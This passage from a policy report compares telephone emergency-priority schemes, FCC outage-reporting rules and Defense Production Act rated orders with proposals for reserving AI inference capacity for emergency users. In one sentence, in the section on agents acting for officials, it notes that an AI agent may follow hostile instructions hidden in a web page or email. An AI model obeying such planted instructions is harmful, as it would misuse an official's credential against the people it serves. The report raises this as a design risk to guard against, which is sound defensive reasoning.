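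The mandatory part covers a shrinking share of communications as carriers retire copper lines and customers move to IP services. Staying on old services can be expensive. GAO reviewed six federal agencies that were late in leaving old telecommunications contracts and found a 206 percent price increase under one contract between February and March 2025. It attributed the agencies' exposure to price increases partly to the phasing out of older technology. A hospital that replaces its traditional telephone line with an IP one may save money, but the carrier, which had to offer priority on the old line, may refuse it on the new one.

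A voluntary scheme can also leave gaps within a single circuit. NTIA described companies that offered priority in only part of their service area, so customers wrongly believed the whole circuit had it. In other cases, a carrier with TSP duties bought the final stretch to the customer's building from a company that had none. NTIA wanted carriers to tell customers which portions had priority, and wanted volunteers to give notice before withdrawing. The current rules contain neither requirement.

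The FCC defined IP-based services broadly, as "services and applications that feature digital communications capabilities" and generally use the internet protocol. It wanted the definition to include technologies that may someday qualify for priority. An AI model that people reach over the internet might fit the definition, although nothing would require its provider to take part. The procedure would also be awkward for the provider, because TSP gives each code to one identifiable service that a carrier can reroute or repair for a particular user, while an AI provider's customers usually share the same chips and copies of the model.

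## Reserving AI capacity for emergency users

The closest AI counterpart to a priority phone call is a request that is processed before others when inference capacity is short. AI providers already sell this kind of priority to businesses, so most of the technical parts of an emergency scheme exist. A government would still have to decide which users should get priority without having to outbid other customers, and how much capacity those users may take.

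### What providers already sell

Providers limit how fast each customer can send requests. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a maximum number of requests per organisation over a set period. The organisation can add its own limits for each workspace, a subdivision of its account. Counting requests is a crude measure because they vary so much in length. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, which covers Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud, also lists per-minute limits on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. These limits count input and output tokens separately.

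Several companies sell priority by the request. Under Mistral's *Priority Tier*, the company processes eligible requests ahead of standard traffic when load is high. The customer must stay within its priority limits, and Mistral must have priority capacity for that model in that region. xAI's *Priority Processing* requires no reservation. The customer adds a setting to the request, and the response shows whether the request got priority. OpenAI charges a premium per token for a similar service, which it renamed Fast mode on July 30, 2026, according to its *Fast mode FAQ*.

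Customers can also reserve throughput. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes a Priority Tier, in which a customer commits to a number of tokens per minute on a specific version of a model for one to twelve months. Anthropic serves these requests before all others and aims for 99.5 percent uptime, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime a month. Requests above the commitment fall back to the standard tier. Anthropic has stopped selling new commitments, and the existing ones do not cover its newest models. OpenAI sells reserved throughput as Scale Tier.

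A separate government deployment goes further, because only government users can reach it. In February 2026 Anthropic was the last of its peers not to supply a new internal US military network, according to the Associated Press story *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Courthouse News Service, 2026). If such a deployment has its own chips, public users cannot take up its capacity. But the chips sit idle when officials aren't using them, just as fixed radio channels reserved for priority calls sit idle when there are none.

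These terms also show whom providers serve first in a shortage. Anthropic presents its Priority Tier as a way to avoid "server overloaded" errors at peak times, so customers with a commitment get through while others see the errors. OpenAI may move some Fast mode requests to standard processing when the service is slow and a customer's traffic is rising too quickly. It does not guarantee speed for GPT-6 Astra even in Fast mode, although some large customers can get credits when older models miss their targets. Both companies promise less for their newest models, probably because capacity for those models is tightest, though neither gives that reason.

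Neither Anthropic's page nor OpenAI's mentions emergency users. A hospital on the standard tier waits behind an advertising agency that has paid for priority. The hospital could buy priority too, but a provider can withdraw the product, as Anthropic did, and priority becomes less useful as more customers buy it.

### How much priority a queue can bear

A simple queue shows how quickly priority loses its value. Suppose one server handles one request at a time and is busy 95 percent of the time. Requests arrive at random, and each takes 10 seconds on average, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). When the server finishes a request, it takes the next priority request if there is one, and otherwise the ordinary request that has waited longest.

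Let S be the mean service time, ρ the total load, and a the part of the server's capacity that priority requests use. Without priority, the mean wait before service begins is

ρS / (1 − ρ) = 0.95 × 10 / 0.05 = 190 seconds.

A priority request has to wait for the request in progress, if there is one. The server is busy 95 percent of the time, and with exponential service times the request in progress has 10 seconds left on average, so this part of the wait averages ρS, or 9.5 seconds. The request also has to wait for any priority requests that arrived before it, which adds a times the priority wait. Solving for the wait gives

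priority wait = ρS / (1 − a)

ordinary wait = ρS / [(1 − a)(1 − ρ)].

| Capacity used by priority requests | Mean priority wait | Mean ordinary wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 190 seconds |
| 2% | 9.7 seconds | 194 seconds |
| 10% | 10.6 seconds | 211 seconds |
| 40% | 15.8 seconds | 317 seconds |
| 80% | 47.5 seconds | 950 seconds |

When priority users take up 2 percent of capacity, they each wait three minutes less and ordinary users wait four seconds longer. At 40 percent, priority users still get quick service, but ordinary users wait more than two minutes longer. The server does the same amount of work either way, so any time that priority users save is added to ordinary users' waits. The ordinary wait grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a), where a is priority users' share of capacity, so a government willing to lengthen that wait by a tenth could give priority users about 9 percent of capacity.

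A real provider has thousands of chips and runs many requests at once. In a pool of 100 such servers, also at 95 percent load, the mean wait without priority is only about one second, because a server soon becomes free. Priority lengthens ordinary users' waits by the same proportion as in the one-server example. For a large provider, priority therefore makes little difference until demand nearly reaches or exceeds capacity. Once demand exceeds capacity, the ordinary queue keeps growing, while a priority request in the one-server example waits about 10.2 seconds if priority users take 2 percent.

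This result may not hold when some requests are long. Suppose 1 percent of requests last ten minutes and the rest about four seconds, so the mean is still 10 seconds. With one server, a priority request now waits nearly three minutes, even at a 2 percent share, because it often arrives during a long request. A larger pool reduces the problem. Preemption would also help, and it could be less disruptive than cutting off a phone call. Since a model produces its answer piece by piece, the scheduler could pause a long request between pieces, save its state and resume it later.

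### Who should qualify

The formulas depend on how much capacity priority users take, not on how many there are. An official who sends one 10-second request every five minutes occupies a thirtieth of a server. An agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, might keep 60 requests running at once, which takes as much capacity as 1,800 such officials. GETS and WPS can enrol people one by one because a person makes one call at a time. An AI scheme would have to give each user an allowance of tokens per minute and keep the total of the allowances small.

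Emergency managers have the strongest claim to reserved capacity because there are relatively few of them, their requests are mostly short (such as translating an evacuation notice or summarising reports from shelters), and a delay of minutes can matter.

Whether a hospital should get reserved AI capacity depends on what it uses the AI for. Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) considers how soon an interruption would do serious harm, and the same test works for AI. Software that summarises a patient's records for an emergency department might pass, while software that drafts insurance claims would not. A hospital should therefore have to register particular uses, each with its own allowance of capacity, as it registers particular circuits for TSP.

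Cyber defenders are the hardest group to reserve capacity for, because their work is urgent and uses a great deal of computing. They may also have trouble getting a suitable model at all. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) describes a June panel discussion on access to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws faster than human teams. AI companies were deciding among themselves who got access. Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, called for a public and transparent process, because private decisions might leave out organisations that critical infrastructure depends on. Another panellist, the consultant Jay Harmon, thought small and rural telecoms companies were especially exposed.

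Garg also pointed out that defenders have to run the model, check what it finds, decide what to fix first and install the fixes, and that many organisations cannot do all of this. A small carrier gains little from faster answers if its only network engineer already has more findings than she can check. Priority makes most sense for a defender under attack, such as one asking a model to trace an intruder through server logs. Routine scans can go in the batch tier, which Anthropic sells for work that can wait.

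An agency might hand out more allowances than the cap permits, assuming that users will not all need them on the same day. That would be fairly safe in a hurricane, because a provider can use chips in other regions. It would be unsafe in a national cyberattack, when hospitals, utilities and defenders would all use their allowances at once, much as officials probably crowded the Wireless Priority Service (WPS) at the 2009 inauguration.

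### Agents acting for officials

GETS identifies a caller by a PIN, and WPS by an enrolled phone. Software usually identifies itself to an AI provider with a key, a long password that belongs to an account. A key shows which organisation is paying, but not whether a request comes from the emergency manager's agent or the payroll system. OpenAI lets customers make Fast mode the default for a whole project, which is convenient for a business, but a similar setting in an emergency scheme would give priority to every routine job in the project.

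The provider cannot rely on the text of the request either, since anyone can type that they are a fire chief. It needs a credential that the agent cannot create itself. For example, a county's emergency office could register an official and her agent with CISA or whichever agency kept the list. When starting an urgent task, she would sign in and approve a temporary credential that names her, the agent, the permitted use and the token allowance. The credential would expire at the end of her shift. The agent would attach it to each request, and the provider would check it before assigning a place in the queue.

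Credentials need an expiry date because people forget to cancel them, as GAO found with the priority-calling accounts of departed agency heads. An AI agent adds another risk because it may follow hostile instructions in a web page or email. Limiting a credential to one use and one shift would restrict the damage, and the official should be able to cancel it immediately. The provider should also record which tier served each request, as xAI and OpenAI already do in their responses, so that an auditor can compare priority traffic with the registered uses.

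Even an honest agent can flood the queue if it gets stuck and repeats a request thousands of times, or starts dozens of helper agents that each send their own. Helpers should therefore share the allowance of the agent that started them. Suppose the county's allowance is 100,000 tokens a minute and a faulty agent requests 2 million. The provider gives priority to the first 100,000 and treats the remaining 1.9 million as standard traffic, much as Anthropic does with requests above a Priority Tier commitment. The county can put the agent in a workspace with its own lower limit to keep some of the allowance available for other staff.

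OpenAI's limit on fast-rising traffic would work badly in emergencies. The company advises customers who change models to shift traffic over a few hours, and it may downgrade requests from those who ramp up too fast while the service is strained. An emergency office may go from almost no requests to its full allowance in ten minutes, possibly when the service is already strained. The office should keep its priority during a sudden rise, as long as it stays within its allowance.

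### When repair order matters

Telephone crews repair circuits one at a time, so they need an order of repair, which TSP sets with five priority levels. An AI provider's customers mostly share the same login system and the same copies of a model. If a faulty update broke the login system, TSP's levels would not help, because reversing the update would restore access for a hospital and an advertising agency at the same time.

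Ranking matters when capacity comes back in steps, as when a data centre loses power and its chips restart in groups. If a fifth of normal capacity returns first, priority users who normally take 2 percent of capacity would fill only a tenth of that, and the provider could give the rest to the public. If they normally take 40 percent, the first step would cover only half of their requests, and the provider would have to rank the priority users among themselves. Keeping the priority class small therefore makes detailed priority levels largely unnecessary.

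Clearing the backlog after an outage may be harder than repairing the fault. If a service that normally runs at 95 percent load fails for an hour and every request waits for it to return, it has 57 minutes of work to catch up on and only 5 percent of its capacity to spare, so clearing the backlog takes 19 hours. Most people would give up long before that, but automated software often keeps trying. If the users with priority access normally take 2 percent of capacity, their backlog would clear in just over a minute. If they take 40 percent, it would take 40 minutes, and nobody else would get an answer during that time.

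For AI, then, priority access achieves most of what priority restoration achieves for telephone lines. The main exception is a separate government deployment, which has its own copies of the model and possibly its own chips. Engineers could therefore repair it before or after the public service, and its users would need to know the order.

### Rated orders under the Defense Production Act

The US government can already put its own contracts first. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to perform contracts that promote the national defence before any other work. These contracts and orders are called "rated". According to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum by the legal research institute LawAI, six federal agencies hold this power, and the Commerce Department administers the rules. Of the two ratings, DX takes priority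 over DO, and both take priority over unrated orders.

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) describes priority under the Act as going to the front of the line for Anthropic's API, with the same product that other customers get. He considers this use of the Act well established, since agencies regularly give priority ratings to defence contracts, including those for software and IT services. LawAI mentions a proposal to use the power for cloud computing in a crisis.

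The Act could also cover civilian emergencies. LawAI cites official guidance that the power extends to cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. During the COVID-19 pandemic, FEMA and the health department used this power to make companies produce masks and ventilators on the government's timetable.

Rated orders would still work as a rough emergency scheme. They have two ranks where TSP and WPS have five, although two may be enough. A more serious weakness is that the ratings don't limit how much capacity rated orders can take in total. Every rated order goes before every unrated one, so a single large military contract could take 40 percent of a provider's capacity and produce the long public waits in the table. WPS avoids this by keeping most channel capacity for the public. A rating also attaches to a contract, which would be hard to negotiate in the first hour of a disaster,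 so agencies would need standing contracts with rated orders they could activate at short notice.

A standing contract would also help because the Act keeps expiring. It lapsed in October and November 2025, as it had in 1990 and 1991, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. They can arguably still place new rated orders under a standing contract that already has a rating.

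Congress has since extended the Act for short periods. A stopgap measure moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The measure became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Act is still in use, and President Trump invoked it in October for oil production, according to Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026).

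House bill H.R. 7688 would extend the Act by five years but narrow the priority power. The President could use the power only for a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. Under the bill, the government could not rate AI orders merely because a popular new product had used up the chips, or during a cyberattack that the President had not declared an emergency. The limit would prevent casual use, but AI priority would be available only after a declaration, whereas a hospital's TSP level applies every day.

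### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The dispute was about how the military could use the company's Claude models, not its priority in the queue for them. The Pentagon had accepted a contract that prohibited using the models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened both to invoke the Act and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein found these threats hard to reconcile, since one treated the technology as essential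 to defence and the other treated its supplier as a danger.

Hegseth could not easily have gotten what he wanted through rated orders alone. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject a rated order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale or if it does not provide the service ordered. The government would probably have needed the Act's broader powers to make a company accept a contract and to allocate the company's services on conditions that the President sets. These powers have seldom been tested. Rozenshtein writes that two administrations used the allocation power for medical supplies during the pandemic, but LawAI says that no administration has used it since the Cold War.

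The legal argument depended on whether Claude without the contractual limits was the same product. The government could argue that it was, because the model would not change. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no version without them. Rozenshtein thought the Act's wording on allocation somewhat favoured the government, though neither side was certain to win. A demand to retrain the model would have been harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product and the order might also raise free-speech questions.

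No court settled the matter. By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act, Lawfare reported, and turned to the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic in March, and the company sued. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story in Federal Times, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected Anthropic's claim that the designation was retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. The majority also took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

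The dispute matters for emergency users because priority access is useless if the provider's rules forbid the request. An emergency contract should therefore specify the permitted uses. For example, a county that wants to use drone footage to find missing people should ask before a flood whether its provider counts that as surveillance. The ban also shows that a government can cut off its own access to a supplier, so an agency that reserves capacity with only one company takes a political risk as well as a technical one.

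### Crowding out, favouritism and bad answers

Giving some users priority takes capacity from others, some of whom also have emergencies, such as a parent asking a chatbot how to treat a burn while the roads are closed. When demand exceeds capacity, the provider may refuse requests instead of making them wait. If demand is 120 percent of capacity and nobody has priority, one request in six fails. If priority users take 2 percent of capacity, the failure rate for everyone else rises from 16.7 to 16.9 percent, which seems acceptable. If they take 40 percent, it rises to 25 percent. The harm to other users is therefore a decisive objection to a broad scheme, but only a weak one to a narrow scheme. A firm cap on priority capacity answers most of this objection, provided that the agency does not raise the cap whenever another group asks to join.

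Customers who have paid for priority could also lose out. If emergency requests went ahead of standard traffic but behind paid priority, the provider would keep its promises to those customers, but the scheme would fail whenever they filled the available capacity. Emergency requests should go first, and new contracts should warn paying customers that they will. If emergency use were capped at a few percent of capacity, those customers would rarely notice.

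The objection about favouritism is harder to answer. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Colin Grabow of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for helping favoured industries. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports a recent example. Both concern subsidies, which come under a different part of the Act, so they are only indirect evidence about rated orders. But a President who can decide what promotes the national defence could give a rating to a political ally's contract and withhold one from hospitals in a state run by opponents.

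Leaving the choice to AI companies would not remove favouritism, since they have customers to please and officials to impress. A better method would follow TSP, with published categories, a named agency that assigns the levels, a right of appeal and regular renewal. The agency could also publish how much capacity each category uses without naming the users. This would make favouritism easier to detect, though an administration determined to reward its friends could still manipulate the categories.

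Some emergency users may also rely on wrong answers. A priority call connects a health officer to a person who can say "I don't know", while a model may confidently give her the wrong dose. Priority doesn't make the answers more accurate, and an official label might make users trust them more. One reply is that officials will use these models anyway and that a long delay in a crisis is also dangerous, but this justifies priority only for uses that the organisation has already tested.

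The reservation should therefore name the model version that the hospital tested. Anthropic's Priority Tier commitments already name a model version. If that version is unavailable, the provider should tell the hospital before switching to a weaker one. Staff should also keep and practise a manual procedure. Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) already takes account of whether a user maintains its own equipment, and an AI scheme could likewise refuse priority to a hospital that cannot work without the model.

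## How carriers report outages to the FCC

A carrier's engineers usually learn of a network failure before officials do, so the FCC requires carriers to report large outages through the Network Outage Reporting System (NORS). The agency created NORS in 2004 in response to the damage the September 11 attacks did to phone service in Lower Manhattan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025). A second system, the Disaster Information Reporting System (DIRS), collects daily reports from disaster areas.

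The eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications* (2026), Part 4 of the FCC's regulations, contains the rules for both systems. They cover landline, mobile, cable and satellite companies, as well as interconnected VoIP providers, whose internet phone services connect to the ordinary telephone network.

### What counts as an outage

Part 4 defines an outage as a "significant degradation" in users' ability to make and keep a connection, caused by a fault or poor performance in the carrier's network. A network that is still running can therefore have an outage if many of its calls fail. The rules don't quantify "significant".

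Carriers have to report an outage to the FCC only if it lasts at least 30 minutes and, in the usual case, potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. An outage that affects 30,000 users for 30 minutes, or 1,000 users for 15 hours, just reaches the second threshold. Carriers do not have to report a 29-minute outage, even if ten million users lose service.

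The word "potentially" matters because most people are not on the phone at any given moment. A landline company counts every working number that lost service, whether or not anyone tried to call. When a switch fails, a mobile carrier multiplies the number of large cell sites that went down by its average number of users per site. For example, a carrier with 100 million users and 50,000 sites averages 2,000 users per site, so losing 15 sites for 30 minutes counts as 900,000 user-minutes. Using an average is simple, but it probably overstates outages in thinly populated areas and understates them in cities.

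Some outages have their own reporting thresholds. A mobile carrier must report the failure of a mobile switching centre after 30 minutes, however many users the centre serves. Companies that run the large exchanges between local networks count blocked calls instead of users, and must report an outage that blocks at least 90,000 calls.

These rules mostly do not cover ordinary internet access. When Verizon's internet customers in the Northeast lost service in early 2021, companies had no duty to report internet outages, so the FCC relied on its own investigation (*Incident Report*, 2021). As of August 2026, the user-minute threshold for mobile carriers still covered only calls, paging and data services on second-generation or older networks. A failure of 5G data alone would not count towards it, even if it cut people off from every online service they use, including AI models.

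### Emergency lines, airports and top-ranked users

Special reporting rules cover 911. A carrier must report if a 911 call centre loses communications for at least 30 minutes, the loss potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes, and the carrier could not reroute everyone's calls. The same thresholds apply when calls arrive without the caller's number or location. If the equipment that directs 911 calls to the right centre stops processing them for 30 minutes, the carrier must report regardless of the number of users. A carrier must also report if 988, the suicide and crisis lifeline, cannot receive, process or forward calls for 30 minutes and the loss potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes.

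Landline, cable and interconnected VoIP companies must also report some outages of at least 30 minutes that affect airports. These include outages that cause an airport to lose its radar or at least half of its air traffic control links, and any that the carrier's reporting staff know have received media coverage. Rose and Simon (2026) report in *Telecom outage triggers rare nationwide FAA ground stop, stranding travelers* that telecommunications outages led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop flights nationwide on November 13, 2026, and that officials gave few details. If the fault was in one of these companies' networks and lasted at least half an hour, the news coverage alone would have made it reportable.

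The same companies must report outages of 30 minutes or more that affect users at levels 1 and 2 of Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP), such as major military installations and nuclear power plants. A county hospital's ambulance dispatch line normally ranks no higher than level 3, so the carrier would not have to report even a day-long failure to the FCC unless the same fault affected many other people.

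### Deadlines and contents

The deadlines run from when the carrier discovers the outage, which may be later than when it began.

| Filing | Deadline after discovery | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 120 minutes | Company, start time, brief description of the problem, effects on service, area affected, contact person |
| Initial report | 72 hours | All relevant information available so far, given in good faith |
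| Final report | 30 days | All relevant information, including anything new or changed, sworn to be true |

The person who files the final report must have authority to legally bind the company to its accuracy. The FCC gets a rough account while the outage may still be going on, and a sworn one after engineers have had time to find the cause. A carrier can withdraw a notification or initial report if the outage turns out not to have met the thresholds, so it has little reason to delay filing until it is certain.

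Interconnected VoIP providers get more time to notify the FCC, with 240 minutes for an outage that potentially affects 911 or 988 and 24 hours for other reportable outages. They do not file an initial report, and the ordinary user-minute threshold applies to them only when service fails completely.

Carriers must also warn the affected 911 or 988 facility by telephone and in writing within 30 minutes of discovering the outage. They give the affected area, the likely effects, the cause as far as they know it and the expected time of repair. The first update is due within two hours. The 30-minute deadline is much shorter than the one for reporting to the FCC because a 911 centre can act on the warning immediately, for instance by publicising another number to call.

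### Who may see the reports

The FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential, for reasons of national security and commercial secrecy. A detailed account of how a network failed could help a competitor or someone planning to attack the network.

Until 2021 the FCC shared the reports only with a cybersecurity centre at DHS. Massachusetts's telecommunications regulator argued that direct access would help state and local agencies give the public accurate information, while some industry groups feared that the data would confuse state agencies. In 2021 the FCC opened both systems to federal, state, territorial and tribal agencies that certify a need to know. According to the Congressional Research Service, each agency gets at most five user accounts, and its users must take security training every year.

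County and city officials do not get direct access. A state agency may pass them information about a specific public safety event that is imminent or under way, but they must keep it confidential and destroy it afterwards.

Agencies with access may publish only anonymous figures that combine at least four providers. If a total covered two companies, each could subtract its own figure to find its rival's. With four, each would learn only the total for the other three. The rule leaves the public with less information in places with little competition, since a state cannot publish the number of cell sites out of service in a county if only three mobile carriers reported. The state also cannot use the data to tell residents which carrier has failed, although someone with a choice of phones would want to know. The FCC can disclose more, and it sometimes publishes an investigation that names the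 carrier.

### Daily reports from disaster areas

The Disaster Information Reporting System (DIRS) collects the state of each carrier's network, area by area. A hurricane can cause hundreds of faults, and reporting each one with its own deadlines would be slow for carriers and hard for emergency managers to use. The FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau activates DIRS for a list of counties before or during a disaster, on its own or together with state emergency agencies, FEMA and CISA. Activation also triggers the Mandatory Disaster Response Initiative (MDRI), under which mobile carriers help one another.

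Carriers file their first report the day after the activation notice and then report every day until the Bureau ends the activation, even if nothing has changed. They list the equipment that is down, whether it has power, and how many telephone numbers have no service. Mobile carriers also give the number of cell sites out in each county. The FCC combines the filings into daily public summaries that don't name companies. It also gets information about 911 centres from other sources, including reports to its Public Safety Support Center, according to an FCC status report covering parts of Virginia and West Virginia.

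A carrier need not file in NORS for an outage in the listed counties if it reports the outage in DIRS on time and its first DIRS report is due before the NORS filing would be. Suppose the Bureau activates DIRS on Monday morning and a cable fails that afternoon. The carrier must still file the NORS notification, because it is due within two hours of discovery and the first DIRS report isn't due until Tuesday. If the cable fails on Wednesday instead, the carrier only has to include the outage in its daily DIRS report.

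For less severe events, the Bureau can use DIRS-Lite, in which carriers volunteer information by email or phone. NORS duties continue during DIRS-Lite, and in 2026 the FCC refused requests to suspend them. It did not want gaps in the NORS record of outages' causes and effects on customers, which a daily list of broken equipment does not include.

### From voluntary to mandatory reporting

The FCC launched the Disaster Information Reporting System (DIRS) in 2007, after a panel on Hurricane Katrina found poor coordination between carriers and officials. Reporting was voluntary for 17 years. The FCC's *Resilient Networks; Disruptions to Communications* (2024) made it mandatory for cable, landline, mobile and interconnected VoIP companies. The rule took effect in April 2024, but companies did not have to comply until February 20, 2025. Broadcasters may still choose whether to report.

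ACA Connects, a trade group for small and medium-sized broadband companies, objected that small operators lacked the staff to file reports during a disaster. Local governments and public safety groups wanted those operators' data, and the FCC sided with them because small companies often serve rural areas that officials would otherwise know little about.

The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (2026), adopted on May 20, simplified reporting a year after it became mandatory. A single form replaces ten worksheets, and a carrier that types in its reports by hand can confirm with one click that nothing has changed since the day before. The order abolishes the final DIRS report, due within 24 hours of the end of an activation, because its repair estimates were unreliable. It also exempts companies that own no network facilities, such as mobile brands that resell another carrier's service, because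 their reports duplicated that carrier's. These companies must still report to NORS, since they often know more than the network's owner about which of their customers have lost service.

The order also adds a requirement that operators of public safety networks (AT&T's FirstNet, Verizon's Frontline and T-Mobile's T-Priority) report on those networks specifically. AT&T and Verizon called this duplicative, and AT&T pointed out that FirstNet customers can already check the network's status through an online portal. The FCC replied that police on one network may need to reach firefighters on another and cannot see that network's portal.

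Only part of the order took effect at once. According to TLP's *FCC Publishes Report and Order to Modernize DIRS in Federal Register* (2026), a law firm's summary, the FCC dropped the final report and exempted companies without facilities starting June 30, 2026. The single form and the one-click option had to wait until the FCC had rebuilt and tested the system. The public safety duty could not begin before November 30, 2026, and also required approval from the Office of Management and Budget and a system ready to accept the reports. The rules published on August 5 included the two June changes but not the public safety duty.

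### The AT&T outage of February 22, 2024

On February 22, 2024, at 2:42 a.m. Central time, an AT&T employee doing routine maintenance added misconfigured equipment to the company's mobile network. The error spread, and three minutes later the network's automatic protection disconnected every device. The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) counts more than 125 million affected devices, 92 million blocked voice calls and 25,000 failed calls to 911 centres.

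Engineers took nearly two hours to reverse the change. They restored FirstNet's infrastructure first, by 5 a.m. As service recovered, millions of phones tried to register with the network at once and congested it. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 p.m., but some calls still failed after that. The whole outage lasted more than 12 hours. Wireless Priority Service (WPS) calls fell to less than two-thirds of their usual number, which suggests that some of them failed too.

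If each device counts as one user, the outage passed 900,000 user-minutes in less than half a second. It became reportable at 3:15 a.m., when it had lasted 30 minutes. If AT&T noticed the failure immediately, its notification was due at around 5 a.m., its initial report on February 25 and its final report on March 23. FCC investigators used AT&T's outage reports, but their published findings omit the filing times, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the deadlines.

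According to the findings, AT&T began notifying FirstNet users at 5:53 a.m., more than three hours after the outage began and almost an hour after FirstNet's infrastructure was working again. It made its first public statement at 7:05 a.m. AT&T told the FCC that it had notified all the affected 911 centres. The 30-minute deadline for doing so was not yet in force.

The Bureau also obtained written answers from AT&T, interviewed AT&T staff, and published its findings on July 22, five months after the outage. One employee had configured the equipment wrongly, and another had loaded the change without the peer review that AT&T's own procedures required. Laboratory tests missed the fault, and so did any tests after installation. The registration systems lacked the capacity to handle the surge of phones trying to reconnect. Within 48 hours of the outage, AT&T had searched its network for equipment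 without the controls that would have prevented it, and added them. It later required staff to confirm the peer review before maintenance work could start.

The Bureau referred the February 2024 outage to the FCC's enforcement staff for possible violations of the outage reporting and 911 rules. AT&T agreed in August 2024 to pay $950,000, but that consent decree covers a different 911 outage, in August 2023 (FCC, *In the Matter of AT&T Enterprises, LLC*, 2024). According to RCR Wireless' *FCC settles network outage issues with AT&T, Altice*, the 2023 outage lasted 74 minutes and blocked more than 400 calls to 911, and the far larger 2024 outage had not yet led to a penalty.

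The FCC appears to have issued no penalty for the February 2024 outage. Such cases can be slow: Kelley Drye's *AT&T Pays $5.25 Million and Agrees to Significant FCC Oversight* (2018), a law firm's account, notes that the settlement over two 911 outages in 2017 came more than a year after the FCC's report. But more than two years have now passed since the report on the 2024 outage. AT&T gave affected customers a $5 credit, and New York's attorney general opened a separate investigation, according to CBS News' *New York launches probe into nationwide AT&T network outage*.

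Claims Journal (2024) reports that the cable company Charter agreed in July 2024 to pay $15 million to settle an FCC investigation into its compliance with the outage notification rules.

### Reliability, burden and secrecy

The FCC argues that outage reports reveal the causes of failures, which experts then turn into best practices for the whole industry. A division of the Bureau analyses the reports for trends. The FCC's argument is plausible, but the AT&T case gives it only limited support. The industry already had a best practice of checking complex changes before and after installing them. AT&T also made its first fixes before the 72-hour report was due, so it would probably have made them without any duty to report. The FCC helped other carriers more by publishing its investigation, in which it warned them about the rush of phones trying to reconnect.

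In January 2026 Verizon had its own nationwide outage, which lasted at least ten hours. The company blamed a software problem, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by ‘Software Issue’*. One more outage does not prove that reporting has failed, since there might have been more without reporting. A proper test would compare the number, length and causes of outages over many years, allowing for network growth. The FCC has the reports to attempt this, but they are confidential, so it would be very hard for anyone else to check the result.

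The stronger argument for reporting is that it helps emergency response. A 911 centre that learns of a failure within half an hour can warn the public, and a county-by-county list of failed cell sites shows emergency managers where people may be unable to call for help.

Reporting appears to cost carriers little. The FCC assumes that each DIRS entry takes ten minutes of an office worker's time, at $35.22 an hour including benefits. It expects activations in 339 counties a year, lasting 14 days on average, with 18 companies that have their own facilities in each county. On those figures, daily reporting under the old forms cost these companies a total of about $537,000 a year. The FCC expects its 2026 reforms to save $4 million a year, almost all of it by exempting companies without their own facilities.

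Small carriers object mainly to the timing of the reports. The Competitive Carriers Association told the FCC that their engineers are often assessing damage, restoring power and making repairs at the same time. An hour of their work in the first days after a storm is worth far more than $35. The one-click option is a sensible answer because it reduces repetitive work while keeping the report. The FCC did not accept that the burden justified ending daily reports.

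The complaint about secrecy is more serious. Two days after Verizon's outage, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Letter to Verizon* (2026) complained that the company had not sufficiently explained the cause to the public. The committee cited 2.3 million outage reports from users of the website Downdetector. Later that month, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026) asked consumers, public safety bodies and government agencies how the outage had affected them. Carriers' filings can show how many people potentially lost service, but the FCC has to ask those people what happened when they could not make a call.

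Carriers have good reason to keep the locations and settings of their equipment secret, but less reason to withhold the cause and length of an outage months after the repair. The AT&T findings show that the FCC can name a company and explain its failure in detail without publishing a map of its network. Earlier bills in Congress would have required the FCC to publish a preliminary report on the number and length of outages after each DIRS activation. None became law, though members had introduced similar bills by December 2025.

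## Outage reports from AI providers

No federal rule like the FCC's Part 4 requires AI providers to report outages. The large providers post incidents on public status pages while engineers are still working on the fault, so in one respect their customers learn more than phone customers do. But each company decides what counts as an incident, when to post it and how much to explain. The overlapping failures of September 3, 2026 showed the limits of this arrangement.

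### The failures of September 3, 2026

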